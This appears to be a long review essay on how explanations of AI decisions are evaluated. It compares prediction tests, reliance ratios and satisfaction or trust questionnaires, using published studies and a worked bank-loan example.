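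AI predictors also know a lot about the tasks. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Predictors given only the task description and class names scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Giving them explanations as well added little to their scores.

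In one test, the classifier sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry, while another listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Those predicting the classifier's answers scored 71.2% with either method.

One remedy is to hide the class names, so that predictors have to learn what "Class 0" means from the examples and explanations, but Poché and colleagues showed that this causes a new kind of leakage. They invented an explanation that only states the hidden name, such as "surgeon" for Class 0, and it beat every real method they tested even though it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including an explanation like this in every such test, much as Shymanski and colleagues used placebic messages, and using more cases that the model gets wrong.

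Good writing can still raise scores less on a prediction test than on a questionnaire. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an AI judge predicted a model's answers to altered questions. Its predictions improved considerably when the explanation quoted the most important sentence in a fixed template, but very little when a language model rewrote the most important evidence as fluent prose.

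This makes predictability a more promising training target than satisfaction. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that helped an AI predictor predict the model's answer to a changed input. Some changed inputs were the original question with a hint removed. Others were related questions written by a language model, and the researchers kept only those on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so that the predictor could not succeed by answering from its own knowledge.

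Training raised a combined score for detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms by 35 points on hints, but it raised accuracy on the related questions by only 2 points. Models trained on hints that argued for an option also didn't improve on hints that argued against one. So the models got much better at reporting a familiar kind of influence, but there is little sign that they became more open about their reasoning in general. Similarly, the bank might train its model to disclose the effect of postcodes and still learn nothing about the effect of late-night applications.

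### Satisfaction scales beside a prediction test

Two experiments tested prediction and also used the satisfaction and trust scales by Hoffman and colleagues, so we can check whether the measures agree. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) asked 207 participants to read the records of 40 people and predict whether a model would put each person's income above $50,000. After each prediction, participants saw the model's answer with a counterfactual explanation, such as how many more hours a week the person would have needed to work for the model to change its answer. They then made predictions for 40 new people without explanations, and filled in both scales.

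One group saw a different target for each individual. A second saw "group counterfactuals", which give the same target (50 hours, for example) for five similar people, so that a pattern is easier to notice. A third saw group counterfactuals and a hint that the person belonged to a group.

| Explanations | Accuracy on new cases | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 81.6% | 26.6 | 24.3 |
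| Group | 83.9% | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Group with hint | 83.2% | 28.5 | 25.9 |

The most accurate group was the least satisfied, but the differences in accuracy and trust could easily have arisen by chance. The paper repeats the confidence result where the satisfaction result should be. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference in satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.06). Warren and colleagues report significant upward trends from the first group to the third on all measures. However, those tests treat the test cases or questionnaire items as the sample, not the people, so they provide little evidence about whether other participants would respond the same way.

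The study also shows why the choice of test cases matters. The researchers used only cases that the model had classified correctly, so participants could do well by knowing who tends to earn more. They were already right about 80% of the time during the first 40 cases. An evaluator could not tell from the final scores whether participants had learned about the model or used common sense.

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) found a clearer disagreement. Its 127 participants predicted whether an app would judge someone over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some saw counterfactual explanations (such as that one drink fewer would have kept John within the limit), some saw causal ones ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units") and some saw only the app's verdict.

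| Explanations | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were much more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones (p = 0.002) and trusted the app more (p < 0.001), but they did not predict it significantly better (p = 0.245). An evaluator who had only the ratings would have overestimated how much more the counterfactual explanations helped people predict the app. Still, the measures agreed on which explanation was best, and people may have rated causal explanations low because they reasonably felt that these added little to the verdict.

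Both studies used true explanations of simple systems, so they can show that satisfaction and predictive accuracy sometimes diverge, but not how a false explanation affects either one. A researcher could easily combine the two designs by giving some participants a counterfactual that names a factor the app ignores and including test cases that would expose the error.

### Predicting a model without knowing how it works

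Even a well-designed prediction test can give a faithful explanation a low score. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's internal weights is perfectly faithful by definition, but nobody could use it to predict anything. A letter listing 38 contributions to a loan decision has a milder form of the same problem. An applicant might predict the model better from one sentence about her postcode, because she would make fewer mistakes applying it. The score depends on both the explanation and its reader, so a low score can mean that the explanation is false, too long or hard to use.

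A high score is also compatible with a false account of how the model works, such as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading rules about bail. Suppose every postcode has a supermarket except the marked-down ones. A letter saying that the bank refuses people who live far from a supermarket would let readers predict every decision correctly, even though the model has no data about shops. The researcher could show that the letter is false only by testing a made-up application, from a marked-down postcode with a supermarket or another postcode without one, because no real applicant would live in either.

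How much this matters depends on what the reader needs. An applicant could use the supermarket letter to decide whether to apply again from the same address, but only until a shop opened nearby. To challenge the refusal, she would need the real reason for it, which the letter does not give.

Loan officers also seldom have to predict a model's output. They can already see it and have to decide whether to accept it. Predicting the output is a proxy task, and Buçinca and colleagues found that results on proxy tasks did not predict how explanations performed when people made real decisions with an AI's help.

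## Does testing whether people rely on the AI at the right times solve the problem?

A reliance test puts people in the loan officer's position. The researcher knows the correct answer to each case, gives participants an AI's advice with or without an explanation, and records whether they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The score does not include participants' opinions of the explanation.

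### The two-step design

In the usual design, participants decide a case alone, see the AI's advice and any explanation, and then decide again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, explain why the first decision is necessary. If a doctor and an AI both miss a tumour, the doctor's final answer matches the AI's bad advice, but the advice did not cause the mistake. They therefore set aside every case in which the person already agreed with the AI, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

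- relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right;
- relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose Anna, a loan officer, judges 100 old loans whose outcomes the researcher knows. She and the model agree on 55 of them, and both are right on 50 of those. In 30 cases Anna is wrong and the model is right. She switches to the model's answer in 24 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. In the other 15 she is right and the model is wrong. She keeps her answer in 6 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4. She accepts most of the model's correct advice but also abandons most of her own correct answers when the model's answer differs.

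The table compares Anna with two colleagues who gave the same first answers and saw the same advice.

| Officer | Switched when the model was right | Switched when it was wrong | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final agreement with the model | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 of 30 | 9 of 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 88% | 80% |
| Ben | 30 of 30 | 3 of 15 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 88% | 92% |
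| Carla | 18 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 88% | 68% |

Anna, Ben and Carla each followed the model in 33 of 45 disagreements, so an agreement rate cannot distinguish them. A trust score might not distinguish them either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but these three follow the model equally often and could honestly report the same trust in it.

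Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for when a person with advice beats the AI working alone. The correct answers that she saves must outnumber the pieces of good advice that she refuses:

relative self-reliance × 15 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 30

For Ben, this is 12 against 0, and his 92% is well above the model's 80%. For Anna, it is 6 against 6, so the bank would do equally well without her. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only for people who, like Ben, do better with advice than either they or the AI would alone.

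Other researchers define the term differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that one scheme counts a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one as "correct AI reliance", while another counts it as "beneficial over-reliance". *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both ratios and the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Some researchers use the "weight of advice" for numerical answers, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). This is how far a person's estimate moves towards the AI's. The switch fraction and the weight of advice both measure how much people follow the AI, whether or not they should.

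Combining the two ratios into one number brings back some of the original problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Anna scores 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33. A stubborn colleague who switched to the AI's correct answer in 6 of the 30 cases and to its wrong answer in 1 of the 15 would score 3.0, although his final accuracy would be 70%, ten points below hers.

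The two-step design may also change the behaviour it measures. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may rely on the AI less than people who see its advice straight away, as most users do.

### Better judgement or more following

A person who can't tell good advice from bad and follows the AI in a random 70% of disagreements would score about 0.7 on relative AI reliance and 0.3 on relative self-reliance. The two ratios add up to more than 1 only if the person follows correct advice more often than wrong advice. Anna's add up to 1.2 and Ben's to 1.8. Carla's add up to 0.6, which is below the total of 1 she could expect from tossing a coin.

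This calculation changes how to read one of Schemmer and colleagues' own results. They asked 199 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only an AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that, according to the attribution method LIME, had influenced it. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them.

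| Advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 4.45 |
| Verdict with highlights | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.08 | 4.40 |

Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it seems to show only that they rarely changed their minds. When people who saw only the verdict disagreed with the AI, they switched about 30% of the time if it was right and 28% if it was wrong. With highlights, the figures were 39% and 31%. That may be a small improvement in judgement, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only just significant (p = 0.05).

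Average trust was almost the same in both groups, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the improvement. People who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. These effects were small, but they are consistent with trust making people follow both good and bad advice.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that researchers should separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Otherwise the results can suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose another officer, Eva, follows the model in 24 of the 30 disagreements where it is right and 12 of the 15 where it is wrong, which is 80% of each. Eva cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice, and the model is right in two disagreements out of three, so following it every time would raise her final accuracy from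 77% to 80%. But an evaluator who compared her 12 mistakes from following wrong advice with her 6 from refusing correct advice would tell her to follow the model less.

Guo and colleagues point out this contradiction in published experiments, where people did worse than the AI alone mainly because they accepted its errors. They split the resulting loss into "reliance loss", which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and "discrimination loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

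In several studies, explanations led people to follow the AI more often, with little or no sign that they got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered accuracy when it was wrong.

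Whether such an explanation looks helpful depends on how good the AI is. If an explanation made Anna follow the model 10 percentage points more often when they disagreed, she would gain three correct answers in the 30 cases where the model was right and lose one or two in the 15 where it was wrong. With a worse model that was right in 15 of these cases and wrong in 30, she would gain one or two and lose three. The explanation and its faithfulness would be the same in both experiments.

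### Plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a real decision, using the same pictures and nearly the same explanations. Each picture showed a plate of food, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It gave either example-based explanations (four similar plates) or rule-based ones, which in practice listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

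In the prediction task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with one kind of explanation in one half of the session and the other kind in the other half.

| Measure | Prediction: examples | Prediction: ingredients | Decision: examples | Decision: ingredients |
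|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Overall accuracy of predictions | 64% | 64% | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | | | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | | | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decision trusted and preferred the version with examples, while those who had to make the decision themselves trusted and preferred the version with ingredients. Of these decision-makers, 68% called the ingredients version more helpful, but as a group they corrected the AI's errors significantly more often when they saw examples (p = 0.01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could see from the example pictures that something had gone wrong.

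Overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Examples showed an advantage only when the researchers analyzed the AI's errors separately from its correct answers. The 48% and 63% come from the 65 people who saw explanations, and probably from only three AI errors per person with each kind of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

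People who saw explanations also reported more trust (3.56 against 3.17) and more understanding (3.84 against 3.67) than people who saw only the recommendation, and they answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). So the higher ratings were a correct sign that explanations helped, but they didn't show which kind was better at exposing errors. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done alone.

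Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains why preferences reversed. To predict the AI's output, people had to study its explanations, and they preferred the examples because they found the ingredient lists more demanding. In the decision task, people could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that participants did this more often with ingredient lists, and perhaps thought the AI more competent because its explanations took more thought.

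A small follow-up study fits this account. In it, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. But with so few participants, this could also be chance, and most of them were graduate students.

The prediction task may have confused participants. It showed them the true fat content, so always giving the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, but participants matched it only 64% of the time. A clearer version might have produced results closer to those of the decision task. The experiment shows that prediction and decision tests can give different results, but not how often they do.

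The decision task also didn't ask people to answer first without help, so the 48% may include people who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI. Random differences in who would have done so should mostly cancel out when comparing the two kinds of explanation, because each person saw both.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) did measure both ratios, and found a different effect. Explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Examples therefore do not always protect people from AI errors. They may have done so with the plates of food because almost anyone can tell churros from sweet potato fries.

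### Puzzles and legal arguments

Language models can explain their answers fluently on almost any subject, which makes their errors harder to notice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran three experiments on the effects of such explanations. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation, which was either text or a heatmap.

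| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. The gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer, which did not raise confidence. An evaluator who had asked only about confidence would have credited the explanation for help that came from the answer.

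The second experiment had five groups of 20 people, one of which worked without AI. Each person attempted ten hard puzzles, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured "error recovery", the share of the AI's errors for which a participant chose the correct solution instead. It was 16.2% (13 of 80) among people who saw a language model's explanations and 37.5% (30 of 80) among people who saw the probability that an AI gave to each option.

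The first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox* when it appeared in April 2026, reported that recovery differed significantly between conditions. But it gave the same test statistic, H(5) = 50.55, for both recovery and accuracy. Two different measures would hardly ever produce the same value, so one of the figures was probably a copying error. In the August revision, the recovery test gives H(3) = 7.59 and p = 0.055, just above the usual threshold for significance. Cohen and colleagues no longer call the difference significant, and they replaced the title.

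A p-value of 0.055 does not show that the conditions were equal, especially with groups of 20. The design is a bigger problem, because even a clearly significant difference would not have shown that the explanations caused it. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle. The researchers also selected puzzles separately for each condition so that each AI would get six right, and the ones DCNet got wrong may have been easier for people than the ones Claude got wrong.

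The third experiment gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and again got six right.

| Support | Followed correct answers | Recovered from errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
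| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations helped people both accept its correct answers and correct its errors, so people followed the model more and were also better at telling when it was right. The advantage in accuracy is large and significant. The evidence on recovery, or correcting the model's errors, is less secure because the revised paper still gives the same statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both recovery and accuracy. Participants also rated these explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, so ratings can point to the most useful explanation.

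In the April version, Cohen and colleagues suggested that words suit verbal arguments better than visual patterns, because readers have to translate a description of a pattern back into shapes. The instructions to the models may also have mattered. Claude explained its best choice for the puzzles, while ChatGPT-5 commented on all four options for the LSAT, so readers could compare a wrong answer with the alternatives. An earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), supports this idea. On LSAT questions and beer reviews, explaining only the AI's first choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Adaptive explanations, which sometimes covered the second choice too, looked more promising but did not significantly improve overall performance.

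In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), which included explanations of both correct and incorrect answers, people who reported more satisfaction or trust, or rated the explanations as more helpful, tended to perform worse.

### Preferred reasoning formats

A user who likes how a model's reasoning is presented may not be able to find mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. The researchers inserted a single error, such as a wrong sum, into some of the solutions, and participants then looked for errors. A false alarm is a report of an error in a correct solution.

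| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Errors located | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Most common of several solutions | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |

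People most often preferred the format that begins with a plan, but they located 57.1% of errors in that format and 95.5% in an ordinary chain of thought. Lim and colleagues conclude that stated preference "diverges sharply" from accuracy. The preference is slight, at 26% to 22%, or 13 people to 11. There were also few false alarms. Each person searched one solution in each format, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably mean about two false alarms and five. The difference in errors located is much less likely to be chance.

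Some of the ratings agreed with performance. Participants said they would rely most on the ordinary chain of thought, and more of them chose it than any other format as the best for detecting errors. For locating errors, most votes went to the series of smaller problems, and participants did locate 90.5% of errors in that format. A general question about preference therefore seems a worse guide to performance than a specific question about the task.

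The study measured a skill that appropriate reliance often requires, but it did not measure actual reliance, because participants only reported how far they would rely on each format. It also did not measure faithfulness. Participants could find an inserted error by checking the sums, without knowing how GPT-5 had reached its answer, and Lim and colleagues say explicitly that they do not treat the solutions as faithful records of GPT-5's computation.

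### A false explanation that improves reliance

The other reliance experiments described here have the same limitation. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, so there was no model for an explanation to be faithful to, and Schemmer and colleagues did not test whether their highlights matched the classifier's reasoning. This matters because people can rely on an AI appropriately even when its explanations are unfaithful.

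People can rely on the AI at the right times even when its explanations are false. Suppose that in all 45 of Anna's disagreements with the model, it recommends refusing an applicant whom she would have approved. The model decides by postcode, but its explanation always says "low income", and income is a good guide to who repays. The explanation then usually looks sensible when the model is right, because the applicant's income is low, but it often looks absurd when the model is wrong, because the applicant is someone like the well-paid engineer.

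Suppose the income explanation fits 27 of the 30 applications the model gets right and 3 of the 15 it gets wrong. If Anna follows the model whenever the explanation fits, both of her ratios improve. Now suppose the bank replaces it with the true explanation, "postcode". This fits every refusal equally well, so it cannot help her tell good recommendations from bad ones. She also dislikes judging people by their address, and follows the model in only 18 of the 30 cases it gets right and 9 of the 15 it gets wrong.

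| Explanation | Faithful | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80% |
| "Low income" | No | 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% |
| "Postcode" | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 74% |

The false explanation works because it makes Anna look at the applicant's income, and a note on the screen saying "check the income" might have done the same. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation when it is wrong, which requires a designer who already knows which answers are wrong. The income explanation works without such a designer because income happens to be a good reason for the decision, even though it wasn't the AI's reason.

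The argument about the two banks applies to the ratios as well as to ratings, because the ratios depend on the case, the advice, the explanation, the person and the correct answer, but not on how the model reached its advice. A reliance test compares Anna's decision with what the borrower later did, whereas a prediction test compares her answer with what the model would do.

Guo and colleagues argue in a footnote that an ideal decision-maker, who perfectly understood what the case and the AI's advice implied, would not change her decision after reading an explanation. On this view, explanations help real people use information they already have, and an invented reason can sometimes do that as well as a true one.

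Experiments with real classifiers also give little reason to expect faithful explanations and good reliance to occur together. In the study by Papenmeier and colleagues, people followed an accurate network's wrong predictions more often when its highlights were faithful than when they were random, though the numbers were small.

Faithfulness helps when the AI's mistake shows in its reasons and the user can recognise it. If an AI has mistaken churros for sweet potato fries, a faithful explanation will mention the fries and most people will see the problem, while an unfaithful one that mentioned churros would hide it. A doctor might reject a diagnosis if a faithful explanation showed that the model had relied on a ruler in the picture.

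But users can often check an answer without knowing how the AI reached it. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld for the view that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. For example, a student can check an AI's proof line by line. If every step holds, the theorem is true, even if the AI found it another way.

### When better decisions are the goal

A reliance test measures whether a particular group of people makes better decisions with a particular kind of advice and explanation. This is the most relevant result for a hospital choosing between two displays for its radiologists, because patients benefit when doctors catch more of the AI's errors. The hospital could reasonably choose a display with unfaithful explanations if it helped doctors catch more errors, provided that nobody used it to find out how the model works.

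It would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the patients changed. Anna's 89% depends on the model making most of its errors about well-paid applicants. If the bank retrained the model and it began making most of its errors about people on low incomes, the same explanation would lead her to accept those errors.

Better decisions by the officer don't make up for an unfaithful explanation when someone needs to know the model's real reason. The income explanation helps Anna decide more accurately, but she would also give a false reason to every applicant she refused. An engineer who wanted to stop the model from using postcodes would look in the wrong place. A regulator asking whether the model discriminates by neighbourhood would get the wrong answer, and Anna's good results might make the bank's account more believable.

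Calculating the ratios also requires knowing the correct answer for every case. A radiologist may get it from a biopsy, but a bank usually learns whether an applicant will repay only after granting the loan. A test on old loans therefore leaves out everyone the bank turned away, including the refused applicant.

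## What are satisfaction and trust scales good for?

The bank can send a questionnaire to all the applicants it refused, although it cannot run a reliance test on them. Their answers can show whether they understood the letters, found them useful and felt fairly treated. No test on the model measures these things, but the answers won't show whether the letters are true.

### The case for the scales

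*User Experience Evaluation of Augmented Reality* (2024), a review from a neighbouring field, describes questionnaires as simple, fast and cost-efficient. They also require less skill than an experiment. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps (highlights on the parts of an input that mattered), most researchers in explainable AI have no training in designing experiments on people. In just over half of the publications it covers, the user study was an addition to a technical paper. A team without training in experiment design could easily write a prediction test that gives away the answer, and would probably do better with a published scale.

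A shared scale should also let researchers compare results across studies, but they seldom can. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused earlier questions. An average of 3.8 on one questionnaire is hard to compare with an average of 4.1 on another. Even with identical questions, people who have just been denied a loan will probably give lower ratings than people who have just received a film recommendation, so comparisons work best within one task.

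The scales are most useful for finding explanations that people can't follow. Readers are the best authority on whether they are confused, so a low rating for clarity is good evidence of a problem. A high rating is much weaker evidence of success, as the bank's false letter shows. The letter listing all 38 contributions to a loan decision would pass a faithfulness test, but the bank could learn from a questionnaire that hardly anyone finished it. The bank would need separate items for clarity and for satisfaction with the reason, because an accurate letter about postcodes might be clear and still make people angry.

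Ratings can also suggest whether people will use an explanation, though the evidence is mixed. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experimental papers. In some of the experiments, people who received better explanations were more willing to use the system, but at least one experiment did not confirm this. A developer with a working product can check whether people use the explanation by recording how often they open it.

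### Feeling informed

The refused applicant may care about getting a reason even if she can do nothing with it. A clear letter can feel more respectful than a bare refusal. Researchers call part of this informational fairness, meaning how well an organisation informs people about a decision that affects them. In one experiment that Reinhard and colleagues cite, explanations improved people's perceptions of informational fairness. A questionnaire is the obvious way to measure such feelings.

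But Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), reporting in *Explainability in Focus* on a Dagstuhl seminar about evaluating explanations, describe informational fairness as a matter of whether the information is sufficient, faithful and adequately prepared. By that standard, the applicant with the false letter was not treated fairly, although she feels she was. Her satisfaction may also harm her, because a person who thinks she knows why the bank refused her has less reason to ask again or complain. Most people in her position would presumably withdraw a good rating on learning that the letter was false. The bank should therefore count feeling informed as a benefit only when the letter is true.

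### Ratings and performance at Georgia Tech

In the Social Security study, people who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar but weaker link among 286 online workers. Participants answered common-sense questions about imaginary people after a virtual agent suggested answers, which were right on nine of the 14 main questions. One group saw only the suggestions, while seven other groups also saw explanations, with a different kind for each group.

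At the end, everyone filled in the trust scale by Jian and colleagues and a new 30-item questionnaire about the explanations. The researchers call this questionnaire a measure of explainability. Its items cover whether the explanations were clear and useful, and whether the participant could follow or repeat the agent's reasoning.

| Explanation | Explainability (30 to 210) | Trust |
|---|---|---|
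| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Table of probabilities | 145 | 61.3 |

Explainability ratings correlated at 0.15 with the number of correct answers (p = 0.01) and at 0.56 with trust. The first correlation is statistically significant but small, with ratings and accuracy sharing only about 2% of their variation. As in the Social Security study, performance may also have influenced ratings rather than the reverse, because participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question.

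Silva and colleagues found no link between the ratings and how often people followed the agent, whether its advice was right or wrong. This makes it harder to explain why the ratings correlated with how accurately people answered, because on the nine questions where the advice was right, following it was the same as answering correctly. The correlation must therefore come from effects too small to detect separately, or from what people chose when they rejected wrong advice.

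On the questionnaire, people rated the table of probabilities significantly lower than every other kind of explanation, including a sentence that presented similar percentages as expert votes. A designer could use this result to choose sentences over tables. But accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups, so the study does not show that the table made anyone's answers worse. The scores also need to be read with caution, because people who received no explanations still gave an average rating of 5.3 out of 7 to items such as "The explanations were useful".

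None of this is evidence about faithfulness. Silva and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand, including those that supported the agent's wrong suggestions, so there was no model for the explanations to describe.

### Expert and lay ratings

Researchers sometimes hope, with some reason, that experts will give more informative ratings. Reinhard and colleagues cite experiments in which laypeople tended to follow AI advice too readily, and other experiments suggesting that people need subject knowledge to understand an explanation.

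However, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about explanation methods they had helped create. None of these findings compares experts' ratings with a faithfulness test. A nurse can judge better than a student whether an explanation would be useful on a hospital ward, but she may know no more about the model.

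### Effects on trust and on decisions

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also differed widely between studies. Sixty of the studies measured trust with a survey or questionnaire, and the other 30 used qualitative methods.

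An average like this mixes good and bad outcomes. According to Reinhard and colleagues, explanations often raise trust, but they may have no effect on it or reduce it when the AI's accuracy is low or moderate. The average therefore cannot show whether people's trust became better calibrated.

Explanations seem to do less for people's decisions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People with AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help. Most of that benefit probably came from the advice, because adding explanations to it improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations in a comparison with 7,706 participants. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person with advice and explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person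 with advice alone about 53% of the time.

Even that figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The added benefit was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was no longer statistically significant.

The two meta-analyses allow a rough comparison. If every trust study had compared equal groups with and without explanations, a correlation of 0.2 would mean a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in trust, more than four times the gain in performance. The true ratio is uncertain because the studies differ and some of the trust results may be correlations between two ratings by the same person. Still, anyone who used a rise in trust to estimate how much an explanation improved decisions would probably overestimate the improvement.

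Explanations may affect perceived understanding more consistently than trust. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises Rong and colleagues' survey of 97 user studies. Explanations made people more confident that they understood the AI, but the effects on trust and satisfaction were unclear. Rong and colleagues cautioned that the extra confidence was not necessarily desirable.

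### How researchers evaluate explanations now

Many papers on explainable AI never test their explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on the subject in a large database. They then searched the titles and abstracts for mentions of human evaluation and read the 253 results. Only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

This figure is almost certainly too low. The second search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", which is probably the most common term. The field study also cites a survey by Peters and colleagues that found 220 user studies from 2012 to 2022, and one by Nauta and colleagues that found user studies in 22% of 312 papers. Nauta and colleagues sampled papers from leading conferences, where the share may be closer to one in five. Even so, most papers claim that a method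 explains something without checking whether anyone understands it.

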